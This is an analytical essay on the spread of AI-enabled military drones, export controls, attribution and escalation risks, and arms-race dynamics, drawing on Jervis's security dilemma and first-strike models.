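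Software spreads more easily than any of these. Researchers publish vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, and anyone can download one and train it further on pictures of military vehicles. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by three scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, observes of AI in general that open-source models are not far behind those of industry and that the United States cannot control what other countries release (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). A drone's program, however, has to run on a small, light computer, and the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Buyers can also get a ready-made guidance module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company,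 for about $300 per drone.

Finished weapons also spread through exports and production agreements. Some of the exports are illegal. The Turkish Kargu, for example, reached Libya despite a United Nations arms embargo. In November 2026 Militarnyi reported that the Ukrainian firm TAF Industries and Canada's Draganfly would make Ukrainian uncrewed systems in Canada. Wartime aid can also create a new producer. McAuliffe writes that Russia could not make one-way attack drones in large numbers at the start of its invasion of Ukraine, so it turned to Iran for technical help and then built up its own capacity.

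The United States is now one of three countries that make versions of the Iranian Shahed drone. SpektreWorks, an American company with possibly as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered the Shahed to produce LUCAS. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were flying the drone in combat less than a year later.

Engineers can also recover software from a wrecked drone. Ukrainian experts recovered stored terrain images from the Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and its code showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognise. An engineer who can read a program to defend against it can often reuse parts of it.

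### The parts of a V2U

Russia's V2U, which Bondar and Mande consider the closest thing yet to a drone with end-to-end autonomy, is built mostly from foreign parts. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) summarises what Ukrainian intelligence found when it examined the model, after Russian forces began using it around Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. The drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203, which contains a module designed by the American company Nvidia. The engine, satellite-navigation receiver, rangefinder and most of the other parts are also Chinese. Sony of Japan made the image sensor, and TE Connectivity, an Irish company, made a relay. The modem had a Russian label but Chinese components, and its SIM card came from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so the drone could use Ukraine's phone network.

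The route by which the Nvidia modules reached Russia is only partly known. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. Customs data that Reuters obtained from C4ADS, a research group, show about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entering Russia through sellers in Hong Kong between August and December 2023. Jackson notes that this figure covers all Nvidia goods and does not show that every shipment was illegal or that Nvidia approved any of them. In the V2U's case, Nvidia designed the module, Leetop sold a computer that contained it, and someone got that computer to a Russian drone maker. Nvidia and Leetop may not have known what it was for. Ukrainian intelligence has named two Russian and two Chinese firms that it says helped to supply and assemble the parts, though its list is not a court finding.

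### Why owning the drone is not enough

Wealth and access to parts do not fully explain which countries have the most AI-enabled drones. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and "organizational capital" it takes to adopt. Organizational capital is roughly a force's ability to change its structure and habits. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes his cases. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and organizational capital, so most navies chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it works. Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted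 it while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, whose older methods had served them well, did not.

Small AI-enabled drones are cheap to buy but hard for armed forces to integrate into the way they fight. If Horowitz is right, a poor force could overtake a rich one because it has fewer habits to unlearn.

The United States and Ukraine fit this prediction. According to Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. A committee of the armed services chose the aircraft, one office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition, and the units that received the drones got no new doctrine for using them. The Army had already spent more than a decade pairing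 an ageing scout drone with attack helicopters. Some units left the drones at home when they deployed, but the Army kept praising the pairing even after announcing the programme's end.

Before 2022, Ukraine took one or two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. It has over thirty training centres and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Some Ukrainian commanders resisted first-person-view (FPV) drones at first, and later fibre-optic ones, because they looked crude, but they gave in when the alternative was losing ground. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

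This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the two countries differ in more than organisation. Ukraine is fighting for survival. A drone worker there may earn $500 a month, about a tenth of the American wage, and Ukrainian factories can use Chinese parts that American law bans from American weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

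A comparison within the American military avoids most of these problems. Use of the Maven targeting software grew rapidly while Replicator was falling short. Headquarters staff could adopt Maven without reorganising combat units, whereas small drones require new training, supply and tactics far down the ranks. LUCAS, a long-range drone, also requires less change because it can be used much like a cruise missile, which American planners already know how to use. These cases support the theory that militaries adopt technology more readily when it requires less reorganisation, although Maven may also have spread faster because software is easier to deliver than hardware.

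Newcomers to these weapons mostly lack experience. A Ukrainian FPV pilot needs about three months of training to be minimally effective. Units also have to keep friendly drones and jammers off the same frequencies. The catapults that launch some larger drones in Ukraine break after about twenty launches, so a unit without spare parts soon cannot launch its drones. Recognition software needs pictures of real targets under smoke, netting and snow, and a country at peace has few such pictures.

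AI may be reducing the skill that drone pilots need by flying the final approach for them. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. So far, though, Ukraine has kept recruiting pilots.

Armed groups don't fit the theory neatly, because a small militia has little bureaucracy to resist a new weapon but also has no data, no testing range and few engineers. Scharre (2026), an American analyst of military technology, argues that affordable drones and AI let smaller states and non-state groups "punch above their weight". Cheap drones clearly do, but there is much less public evidence that AI does, and even the disputed Libyan case involved government forces. A group with a state sponsor could skip much of the learning, because the sponsor can provide trained instructors and tested software along with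 the drones.

### What export controls miss

The main international rules on missile exports were written when long-range weapons were large and hard to build. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 governments, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A V2U drone carries up to 3.5 kilograms. The regime's rules are looser for other drones with that range, including the Shahed family, and give each government more room to approve a sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls on conventional arms and on civilian goods with military uses. China makes most of the parts in a V2U and belongs to neither arrangement.

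Even governments that want to block exports of parts for AI-enabled weapons struggle to tell military sales from civilian ones. A licensing officer can recognise a rocket motor, but an Nvidia Jetson computing module bound for a drone is identical to one bound for a warehouse robot. Banning such sales altogether would hurt a large civilian industry. Software is even harder to control, since people abroad can download a published model without going through customs.

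The controls still restrict complete missiles, large drones and many specialised engines and sensors. Sanctions, which target particular buyers and sellers, can also make common parts more expensive and slower to obtain. Ukraine has sanctioned 55 companies involved in AI-equipped drones, ten of them Chinese, according to its National Security and Defense Council. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) argues that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components, which is a reason to keep up the pressure. It also means that Russia is still getting them. DW reported that German-made transistors were found in the Geran-5, one of Russia's newest attack drones.

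Export controls on the computers used in these weapons probably slow armies more than armed groups. An army that wants 100,000 identical computers needs a large, steady supplier whose shipments appear in customs records, while a militia that wants fifty can buy them from ordinary retailers.

### From a small attack to a large war

Wider ownership of AI-enabled weapons could lead to war between major powers, but only if several things happen. First, cheap weapons have to give a small state or armed group the means to hit something a major power values, such as an airbase. The attacker then has to use them either against the wishes of its patron (the larger country that arms or protects it) or in a way that lets the patron deny involvement. The major power that was attacked has to blame the patron, rightly or wrongly, and retaliate against it. Finally, the patron has to fight back. If any of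 these steps fails, people may still die, but the major powers do not go to war over the attack.

The spread of these weapons makes blame harder to assign. Wreckage usually identifies a drone's maker but not who launched it, and when designs are copied, even the maker is harder to identify. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail, because a government that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation.

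Autonomy also removes the radio signal that a defender can sometimes trace from a piloted drone back to its operator. The Molniyas that Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that attacked the petrol station transmitted nothing, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. (The missing antennas also make it much more likely that these drones chose their own final targets, since no pilot could have confirmed the choice.) But an autonomous drone has to carry its instructions, and stored terrain images can reveal the planned route and perhaps where it began. An attacker can avoid leaving that evidence by encrypting the drone's computer or making sure that the explosion destroys it.

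A drone attack in Kuwait on 26 November 2026 killed two Italian technicians at an air-defence station. They worked for the Italian arm of Rheinmetall, a German arms company, according to CNA's *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026). Kuwait and Italy blamed Iran. An official account in The New Indian Express' *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026) called the drones "Iranian-made", but Iran has supplied drones to others, so their origin does not establish who launched them.

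Iran denied any role. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the attack a possible "precooked recipe for war" and offered joint investigations with Kuwait and Italy (Free Press Journal, *'Precooked Recipe For War'*, 2026). Iranian state television alleged a scheme to draw the United States and Europe into a wider war (PressTV, *Iran rejects Kuwait attack claims, warns of Israeli plot*, 2026). Four days after the attack, a foreign ministry spokesman complained that nobody had produced evidence (Xinhua, *Iran describes deadly drone attack on Kuwait as "false-flag" operation*, 2026).

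Iran had been attacking American forces in the region for months, which makes the accusation plausible but would also have made Iran easy to frame. The denials are weak evidence either way, since a government would probably deny the attack whether or not it was responsible. The case supports the claim that a few drones can kill citizens of a NATO country and leave the sponsor in dispute. It does not test the later steps, because neither Kuwait nor Italy is a major power and no major power had promised to fight for Iran. The official descriptions also do not establish that the drones used AI.

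On 13 November American forces reportedly drove off about six suspected Iranian drones near RAF Lakenheath, a British base in England that the US Air Force uses. International Business Times' *The U.S. Military Reportedly Warded Off Potential Drone Attack* (2026) describes the drones' purpose and Iran's role as unverified. A small drone could not fly from Iran to England, so if Iran was responsible, somebody probably launched them from nearby. Such an operation would be very hard to attribute to a government.

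Sceptics reply that major powers have strong reasons to keep local conflicts from becoming wars between them. Patrons often restrain their clients. In 1991 the United States persuaded Israel not to retaliate when Iraq fired missiles at its cities. Major powers also avoid open war with each other even when they know who is involved. Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans in the Korean War, and Washington kept quiet about it rather than face pressure to widen the war.

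Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases, is the best recent evidence that a client state can attack a nuclear power without drawing its patron into the war. Ukraine depended on American weapons and intelligence, but the White House said that Ukraine had not told President Trump in advance. By that account, a client struck one nuclear power without consulting the other, which is close to what the pessimists fear. Russia retaliated against Ukraine, not the United States. But the risk of Russia misreading the attack was low, because Ukraine claimed responsibility and Russia had no reason to think that Washington was about to attack.

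An attack by people armed from another state has led to a major war before. In 1914, officers in Serbian military intelligence armed the young men who killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary held Serbia's government responsible, Germany encouraged its ally rather than restraining it, and Russia backed Serbia. The assassination was only one cause of the war, since all of those governments already expected one and had plans for it. Similarly, a disputed drone attack would be most dangerous between rivals that already suspected each other of preparing to strike.

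Cheap autonomy could also make it harder for patrons to restrain their clients. A patron can withhold missiles, satellite links or targeting data, much as SpaceX cut off Russia's drones from Starlink. It has less leverage over a client that builds drones from retail parts and no longer needs a satellite link. For now, most clients still depend on outsiders for training, intelligence and the heavier weapons that drones cannot replace. The organisational barriers that slow the spread of these weapons therefore also help patrons keep control.

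## Why rivals arm when both would prefer restraint

Major powers cannot fully control what their clients build, but they decide how many AI-enabled weapons to buy for themselves. Two governments may both believe they would be safer if neither bought any, yet still buy thousands. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe.

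*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the best-known account of why rivals arm when both would prefer restraint. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else, but states have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that large could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended. And because no world government enforces promises, Germany had to consider what a later British government might do with the same ships.

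### A game of restraint

Jervis uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to explain the problem. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well. A hunter who suspects that someone else will run off after a rabbit has a reason to chase one first, even though he would rather share the stag.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to deploy a new class of autonomous drone, and neither can see the other's decision before making its own. The table shows how good each outcome is for A on an arbitrary scale. B's payoffs mirror A's.

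| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A deploys | 3 | 2 |

Two rival countries, A and B, may both deploy AI-enabled weapons even though each likes mutual restraint best. Suppose restraint is worth 4 to each country if the other also restrains and 0 if the other deploys, while deploying is worth 3 if the other restrains and 2 if it deploys. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and deploying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If A is 60% sure that B will restrain, restraint is worth 2.4 and deploying 2.6, so A deploys. If B reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of 4, even though neither was trying to gain an advantage.

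Jervis thinks the fear of restraining alone drives the dilemma more than anything else. If A had air defences good enough to raise its payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, it would need to be only 50% sure that B would restrain too. Making an arms competition more costly, so that the payoff for mutual deployment falls from 2 to 1, would also lower the threshold to 50%.

Now suppose that deploying alone is worth 5 to A, perhaps because it would let A settle a territorial dispute on its own terms. Deployment is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every probability. A should deploy even if it is certain that B will not. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance does not solve it, because A's best outcome is to deploy while B holds back.

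But governments face such choices year after year, and Jervis points out that indefinite repetition makes the Prisoner's Dilemma much more like the stag hunt. Suppose each side holds back until it catches the other deploying, then deploys permanently. If B would catch A within a year, cheating gives A 5 once and 2 in every later year, while restraint gives A 4 every year. Restraint is better for A if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. If B would take five years to notice, A must value each year's payoff at least about 80% as much as the previous year's. Many governments may be that patient. But a hidden lead of five years might also let A win a war, leaving no later rounds in which B could respond.

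### Jervis's two variables

The payoffs depend partly on whether weapons favour attack or defence, which is Jervis's first variable. Attack has the advantage, in his sense, when it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its land than to hold one's own. One way to judge this is by how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack.

Suppose the answer is 50 cents. If A spends an extra $100 million, B can restore its security with $50 million. A may respond with $25 million, and the increases shrink until the two sides together have spent about $200 million. If the answer is $1.50, B needs $150 million, A then needs $225 million, and the increases keep growing until one side runs out of money or patience. (Whether it pays to strike first is a separate part of this balance, and it bears on crisis stability.)

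The second variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade a neighbour, so a country that buys only forts can protect itself without threatening anyone. If states can tell the difference, peaceful states can recognise one another, and everyone gets some warning when a country starts buying weapons for an attack. Governments could also agree to ban offensive weapons. When diplomats tried to draw this line between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga objected that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

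Jervis thought this went too far, because weapons that cannot travel deep into enemy territory are mostly defensive. He admitted that the test has exceptions. Egypt, for instance, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons to cover the battlefield. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
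| **States cannot tell weapons apart** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
| **States can tell weapons apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis placed Europe before 1914 close to the doubly dangerous world, in which attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can't be distinguished from defensive ones. He thought most periods of history came closest to a world in which the weapons are still indistinguishable but defence has the advantage.

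### Where AI-enabled weapons fit

In theory, cheap weapons that can find and hit moving targets should favour defence on land and at sea, since an invader has to leave cover and move. The argument predates drones. Jervis described missiles costing $20,000 that could destroy tanks costing half a million. The first analyses of the 1973 war concluded that such missiles had restored the defender's advantage, but later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to judge the question.

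AI-enabled weapons also make long-range bombardment cheaper. The defender has to protect every power station because the attacker needs to get through to only one. Bombardment alone does not take territory, so under Jervis's definition it does not give attack the advantage, but it can still frighten a government into arming. The same technology could therefore make invasion harder and leave both sides feeling less safe, and the fighting in Ukraine offers evidence of both effects.

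Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects data centres to direct enormous drone forces, which would favour major powers over small ones. This contradicts the common hope that cheap drones will let small states hold off large ones. His main example is an imagined version of the 2026 war with Iran, in which the United States has the AI-enabled drones it lacked in the real one and sends tens of thousands of them a day in coordinated attacks. His claim is a forecast, since no country has shown that it can coordinate attacks on that scale.

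Governments also have to buy weapons before they know whether the technology favours attack or defence. In 1914 most European leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage, and they armed and planned on that basis, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. A mistaken belief that drones favour the attacker could have the same effect on budgets as a correct one.

Telling defensive from offensive AI-enabled weapons is harder than telling a fort from a tank. A country might keep drones on its coast to attack landing craft. A software update could add mobile missile launchers to the objects they recognise. Camera navigation could let them keep operating after their radio link fails, up to the limit of their fuel. Another setting could let them attack without an operator's approval. An inspector who counted the drones before and after these changes would find the same number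 of identical aircraft. Ferguson regards reliable verification as nearly impossible because governments can hide or falsify software and training data.

Hidden software makes restraint less attractive in both versions of the game. It lowers *p*, because A cannot check what B has done, and it lets B cheat for longer before A finds out. It also shortens the warning that Jervis expected peaceful states to get. Building a fleet of bombers takes years, but a software update could change within days what a fleet of drones can do.

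Hardware limits what a drone can do, whatever its software. A small drone with a range of 20 kilometres cannot cross from Taiwan to the Chinese mainland, which is about 130 kilometres away at the nearest point. That makes it mostly defensive, unless someone carries it closer to its target, as Ukraine did when it hid drones in trucks for Operation Spiderweb. Crews also need time to train with new functions, and foreign intelligence services may notice the exercises. Long-range drones pose a much worse problem because the same drone can reach either an invasion fleet or an opponent's air bases.

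### What the United States has asked for

The Pentagon intended Replicator, the drone programme that missed its August 2025 target, to counter China. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon dissolved the programme in late 2025 and moved the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). In April 2026 it asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

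That is about a 240-fold increase, but it exaggerates the change in American policy because other parts of the Pentagon were already spending on autonomy. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported that the previous year's request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. For 2027 the Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and the supply of forces under attack (DefenseScoop, 2026). The two categories do not match exactly, but about fourfold is a better estimate of the increase.

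Congress may provide only a small part of the money requested for DAWG. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides the Pentagon's request into $1.1 trillion of ordinary annual funding and $350 billion of mandatory funding. Most of DAWG's money was in the mandatory part, which the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate (Breaking Defense, 2026). In November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

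The ordinary spending bills provide far less. The House Appropriations Committee would give DAWG $1 billion. The draft described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion for the group, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The same committee also cut a $17 billion request for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the project's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

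Congress did not intend this reduction as restraint, though its size might make it look that way to Beijing. The senators complained that the Pentagon was paying for permanent needs with one-time money, and noted that it had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. The Pentagon also has other ways to pay. In June its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider how many "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

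American officials give several reasons for the spending. Jules Hurst, the acting head of the Pentagon's budget office, said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as "increasingly aligned adversaries". It also cites munitions shortages that American operations in 2026 exposed. China is an important motive, but the United States would have reasons to buy drones even if China were not a rival.

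### What China and Russia have said and shown

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Jingdong Yuan, 2026) draws on the army's newspaper, the defence ministry and Chinese military journals, which describe military AI as both an opportunity and a threat. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should develop "unmanned intelligent combat forces" faster. The military has set goals for 2027, its centenary, and for 2035. In 2020 a defence ministry spokesperson justified the effort by calling intelligent military systems a major trend in global military development, presenting China as keeping up with other countries.

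Another phrase in these writings, "overtaking on the curve", suggests more ambition. It means using a change in technology to pass a stronger rival, in this case the United States. Yuan judges that China has not yet done so in military AI but is closing the gap quickly. Its military is working on uncrewed land, air and underwater vehicles, and on robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

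Yuan reports that Chinese analysts also fear AI could help American surveillance find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and help American missile defences stop any missiles that survived an attack. They expect American military AI to speed up an arms race. In the game's terms, Chinese writers worry about ending up with 0, but some also seem interested in the payoff for getting ahead.

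At a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China showed its designs for jet drones to accompany crewed fighters. Governments choose what to show at parades, so foreign planners could learn little from this one about how many of the aircraft work, and almost nothing about their software. They are likely to assume that the drones are capable, because underestimating them could lose a war, while overestimating them would only waste money. China's government announced a 7.2% rise in its defence budget for 2025, but it does not publish a figure for AI-enabled weapons that could be compared with the American one.

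Russia's case is different because it is already fighting a large war. In June 2025 Putin told officials planning future weapons purchases that Russia was creating a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. Russia is doing this mainly because of the war in Ukraine, and it would want more drones even if the United States and China had none.

Ferguson puts Russia in the worst position of all the major powers because it is behind in chips, data centres and advanced AI models. This is probably right about Russia's AI industry, but it is not a reliable measure of its weapons. Russia has already built drones that use small foreign computers to recognise targets, and it did not need a leading AI laboratory.

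This conduct does not show which version of the game the three countries are playing, because a government would buy drones whether it was frightened or ambitious. The best test would be for one of them to hold back where the others could see it, but no major power has yet tried that on a large scale with AI-enabled weapons.

Official documents tend to leave out the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did. Modern budget requests rarely discuss mutual restraint either, but they are written to justify spending, so the omission does not prove that leaders have never considered it.

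### Is this an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. It finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. They do accept that this competition could include an arms race in military applications, so their objection does not rule out an arms race in armed drones.

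A better objection is that armies are simply modernising. They replace old weapons when technology changes, much as they once replaced horses with trucks, and a rival's purchases may have little to do with it. The timing partly supports this. China set its main goals before the American surge in spending, and that surge followed years of drone warfare in Ukraine. The Senate committee also puts its defence bill at 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average, though it is the largest annual defence bill in American history after adjusting for inflation.

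Military spending as a share of GDP is a poor measure of a race in cheap weapons because it also includes salaries, fuel and aircraft carriers. If the Pentagon made the trade that Michael described, it could greatly expand its drone forces without raising its total spending.

There is also direct evidence that the rivals are reacting to each other. The Pentagon created Replicator to counter China, and Chinese analysts follow American military AI closely and describe it as a danger to their nuclear forces. If China cancelled its drone programmes, the United States would probably still buy many short-range drones and defences against Iranian drones, but it would have much less reason to buy long-range drones for the Pacific. The evidence fits modernisation with some racing better than it fits either alone.

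Modernisation can still produce a security dilemma, as when Britain's navy threatened Germany even though Britain needed it to protect trade. Whether countries are modernising for their own reasons or reacting to a rival matters more for what governments can do about the problem. Limits on both the United States and China could stop much of the build-up if they are mainly reacting to each other, but if each is mainly learning from the war in Ukraine, a promise of restraint from one would change the other's plans much less.

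### Would a clear lead be safer?

An arms race might be less dangerous if one side won it decisively. A government far ahead could take the time to test its weapons properly, and a rival far behind would have little hope of winning a war. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with the economics of patent races. In the model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

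The model supports the claim that a leader has more time to be careful. It gives less reason to think that the country behind will accept its position. A clear American lead would leave China close to the 0 in the table, where fear is strongest. If that lead included the ability to find Chinese missile launchers, China would have a strong reason to build more of them. Jervis argues more generally that a state that becomes safe by being stronger than everyone else can also exploit them, so the other states arm.

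The history of nuclear diplomacy gives this worry some support. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises. They argue that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This is a single case with many other causes, including the early Cold War, but it is a reason to doubt that a rival would sign an agreement that kept it behind.

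Rivals would also struggle to tell who had the lead. American companies have the strongest AI models. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, but notes that China lacks combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979. Russia has plenty of combat data but a weak AI industry. Because so much of a weapon's performance depends on software that rivals can't see, two rivals could both think they were ahead and become bolder, or both think they were behind and hurry. A lead based on cheap computers and published software might also not last long.

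Jervis preferred an arrangement in which each state could survive being cheated, but both would lose heavily in the long run if cooperation broke down. He favoured this over either a lead or simple parity. In the game, it raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 and lowers the payoff for mutual deployment from 2 to 1. Restraint then becomes the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will restrain too. With AI-enabled weapons, each side would need defences that could withstand a surprise, and would have to believe that no software update could turn its rival's defences into a means of attack.

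## How speed creates pressure to act first

A surprise attack is most dangerous when it is over before the victim can respond. AI makes several parts of an attack faster, so many analysts worry that governments will feel they have to strike first. This worry combines three kinds of speed that AI affects very unequally: how fast a weapon reacts, how fast a commander can find and attack targets, and how fast a government decides whether to go to war.

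### Weapons, commanders and governments

The Close-In Weapon System reacts in less than a second when a missile approaches a ship. AI could give the same speed to weapons that move around and look for targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two rival swarms close together during a crisis. If either swarm detects signs of an attack, it has a split second to evade or hit back, but what it detected might be sunlight that its software mistook for a rocket flame. Neither military could test this encounter beforehand without the other's software.

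AI has made the most measurable difference in a commander's targeting cycle, which takes hours or days. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an American army corps using the Maven targeting software in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project behind Maven, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

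Other parts of the cycle have not sped up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that American forces still use a decades-old 72-hour timeline to plan each day's air missions. Much of the data that software would need to shorten that timeline is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. People also have to check the software's output, and critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

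A government usually takes days to decide on war. Leaders have to find out what happened, work out what the rival wants, consult allies and persuade one another. AI can summarise intelligence, but it does little to help leaders persuade one another faster. The American campaign against Iran is evidence only of how quickly commanders can act, because the president had already chosen to go to war when the strikes began.

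### From a fast weapon to a hurried government

Faster attacks may push governments to act first. A country could lose important forces before its leaders have time to consult. Leaders who foresee this may authorize commanders or machines to respond without asking. Each side may then suspect that its rival has done the same, expect less warning and have more reason to go first.

Attacks are becoming faster, but AI shortens the time needed to choose targets far more than the time needed to reach them. A drone that flies at 500 kilometres an hour needs 18 minutes to cover 150 kilometres, however quickly someone picked its target. The larger change is in preparation. If staff need ten minutes instead of a day to plan a large attack, the rival has less chance of noticing it beforehand.

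Whether a country could lose its forces before its leaders can consult depends on how those forces are arranged. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours, without any AI, because the aircraft were standing on known airfields. Iran, by contrast, kept attacking American forces for months after the American air campaign. A large country is very unlikely to lose a war in an afternoon, but it could lose a fleet or an important airbase that quickly. Michael Horowitz said at an event described in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he adds that governments may fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

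That fear could lead them to delegate authority in advance, as President Eisenhower did in the late 1950s when he gave some American commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Garcia warns in *AI in military decision-making* that leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers may feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation.

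The danger of delegating authority depends on what that authority covers. Letting a ship shoot down incoming missiles does not commit anyone to a wider war, but letting it attack the place they came from might. Altmann and Sauer point out that some automatic defences already fire back at the source of incoming fire. If the source is a mortar two kilometres away, the fight stays local, but the same rule applied to a missile from a mainland base would carry the war onto the rival's territory. Schelling (1980), an American economist, observed that a person with delegated authority cannot necessarily reproduce the decision a president would have reached. A machine applying a rule written months earlier is even less likely to do so.

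The last step, fear of what the rival has delegated, has the least direct evidence. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he worried about facing a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Software and secret orders determine this authority, so each side could fear that the other had granted it even if neither had. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack. The paper is about much more advanced AI, but the mechanism it describes only requires that leaders be afraid.

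### The arithmetic of striking first

In Schelling's best-known example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects to be shot.

A simple model shows how frightened a government has to be before it attacks. Suppose striking first costs a country L1, being struck first costs it L2, and peace costs nothing. If the country thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*, waiting costs it *p* × L2 on average. Striking costs L1 whatever the rival was planning. The country therefore does better by striking if *p* is greater than L1/L2. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". (Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, an American research organisation,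 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers.)

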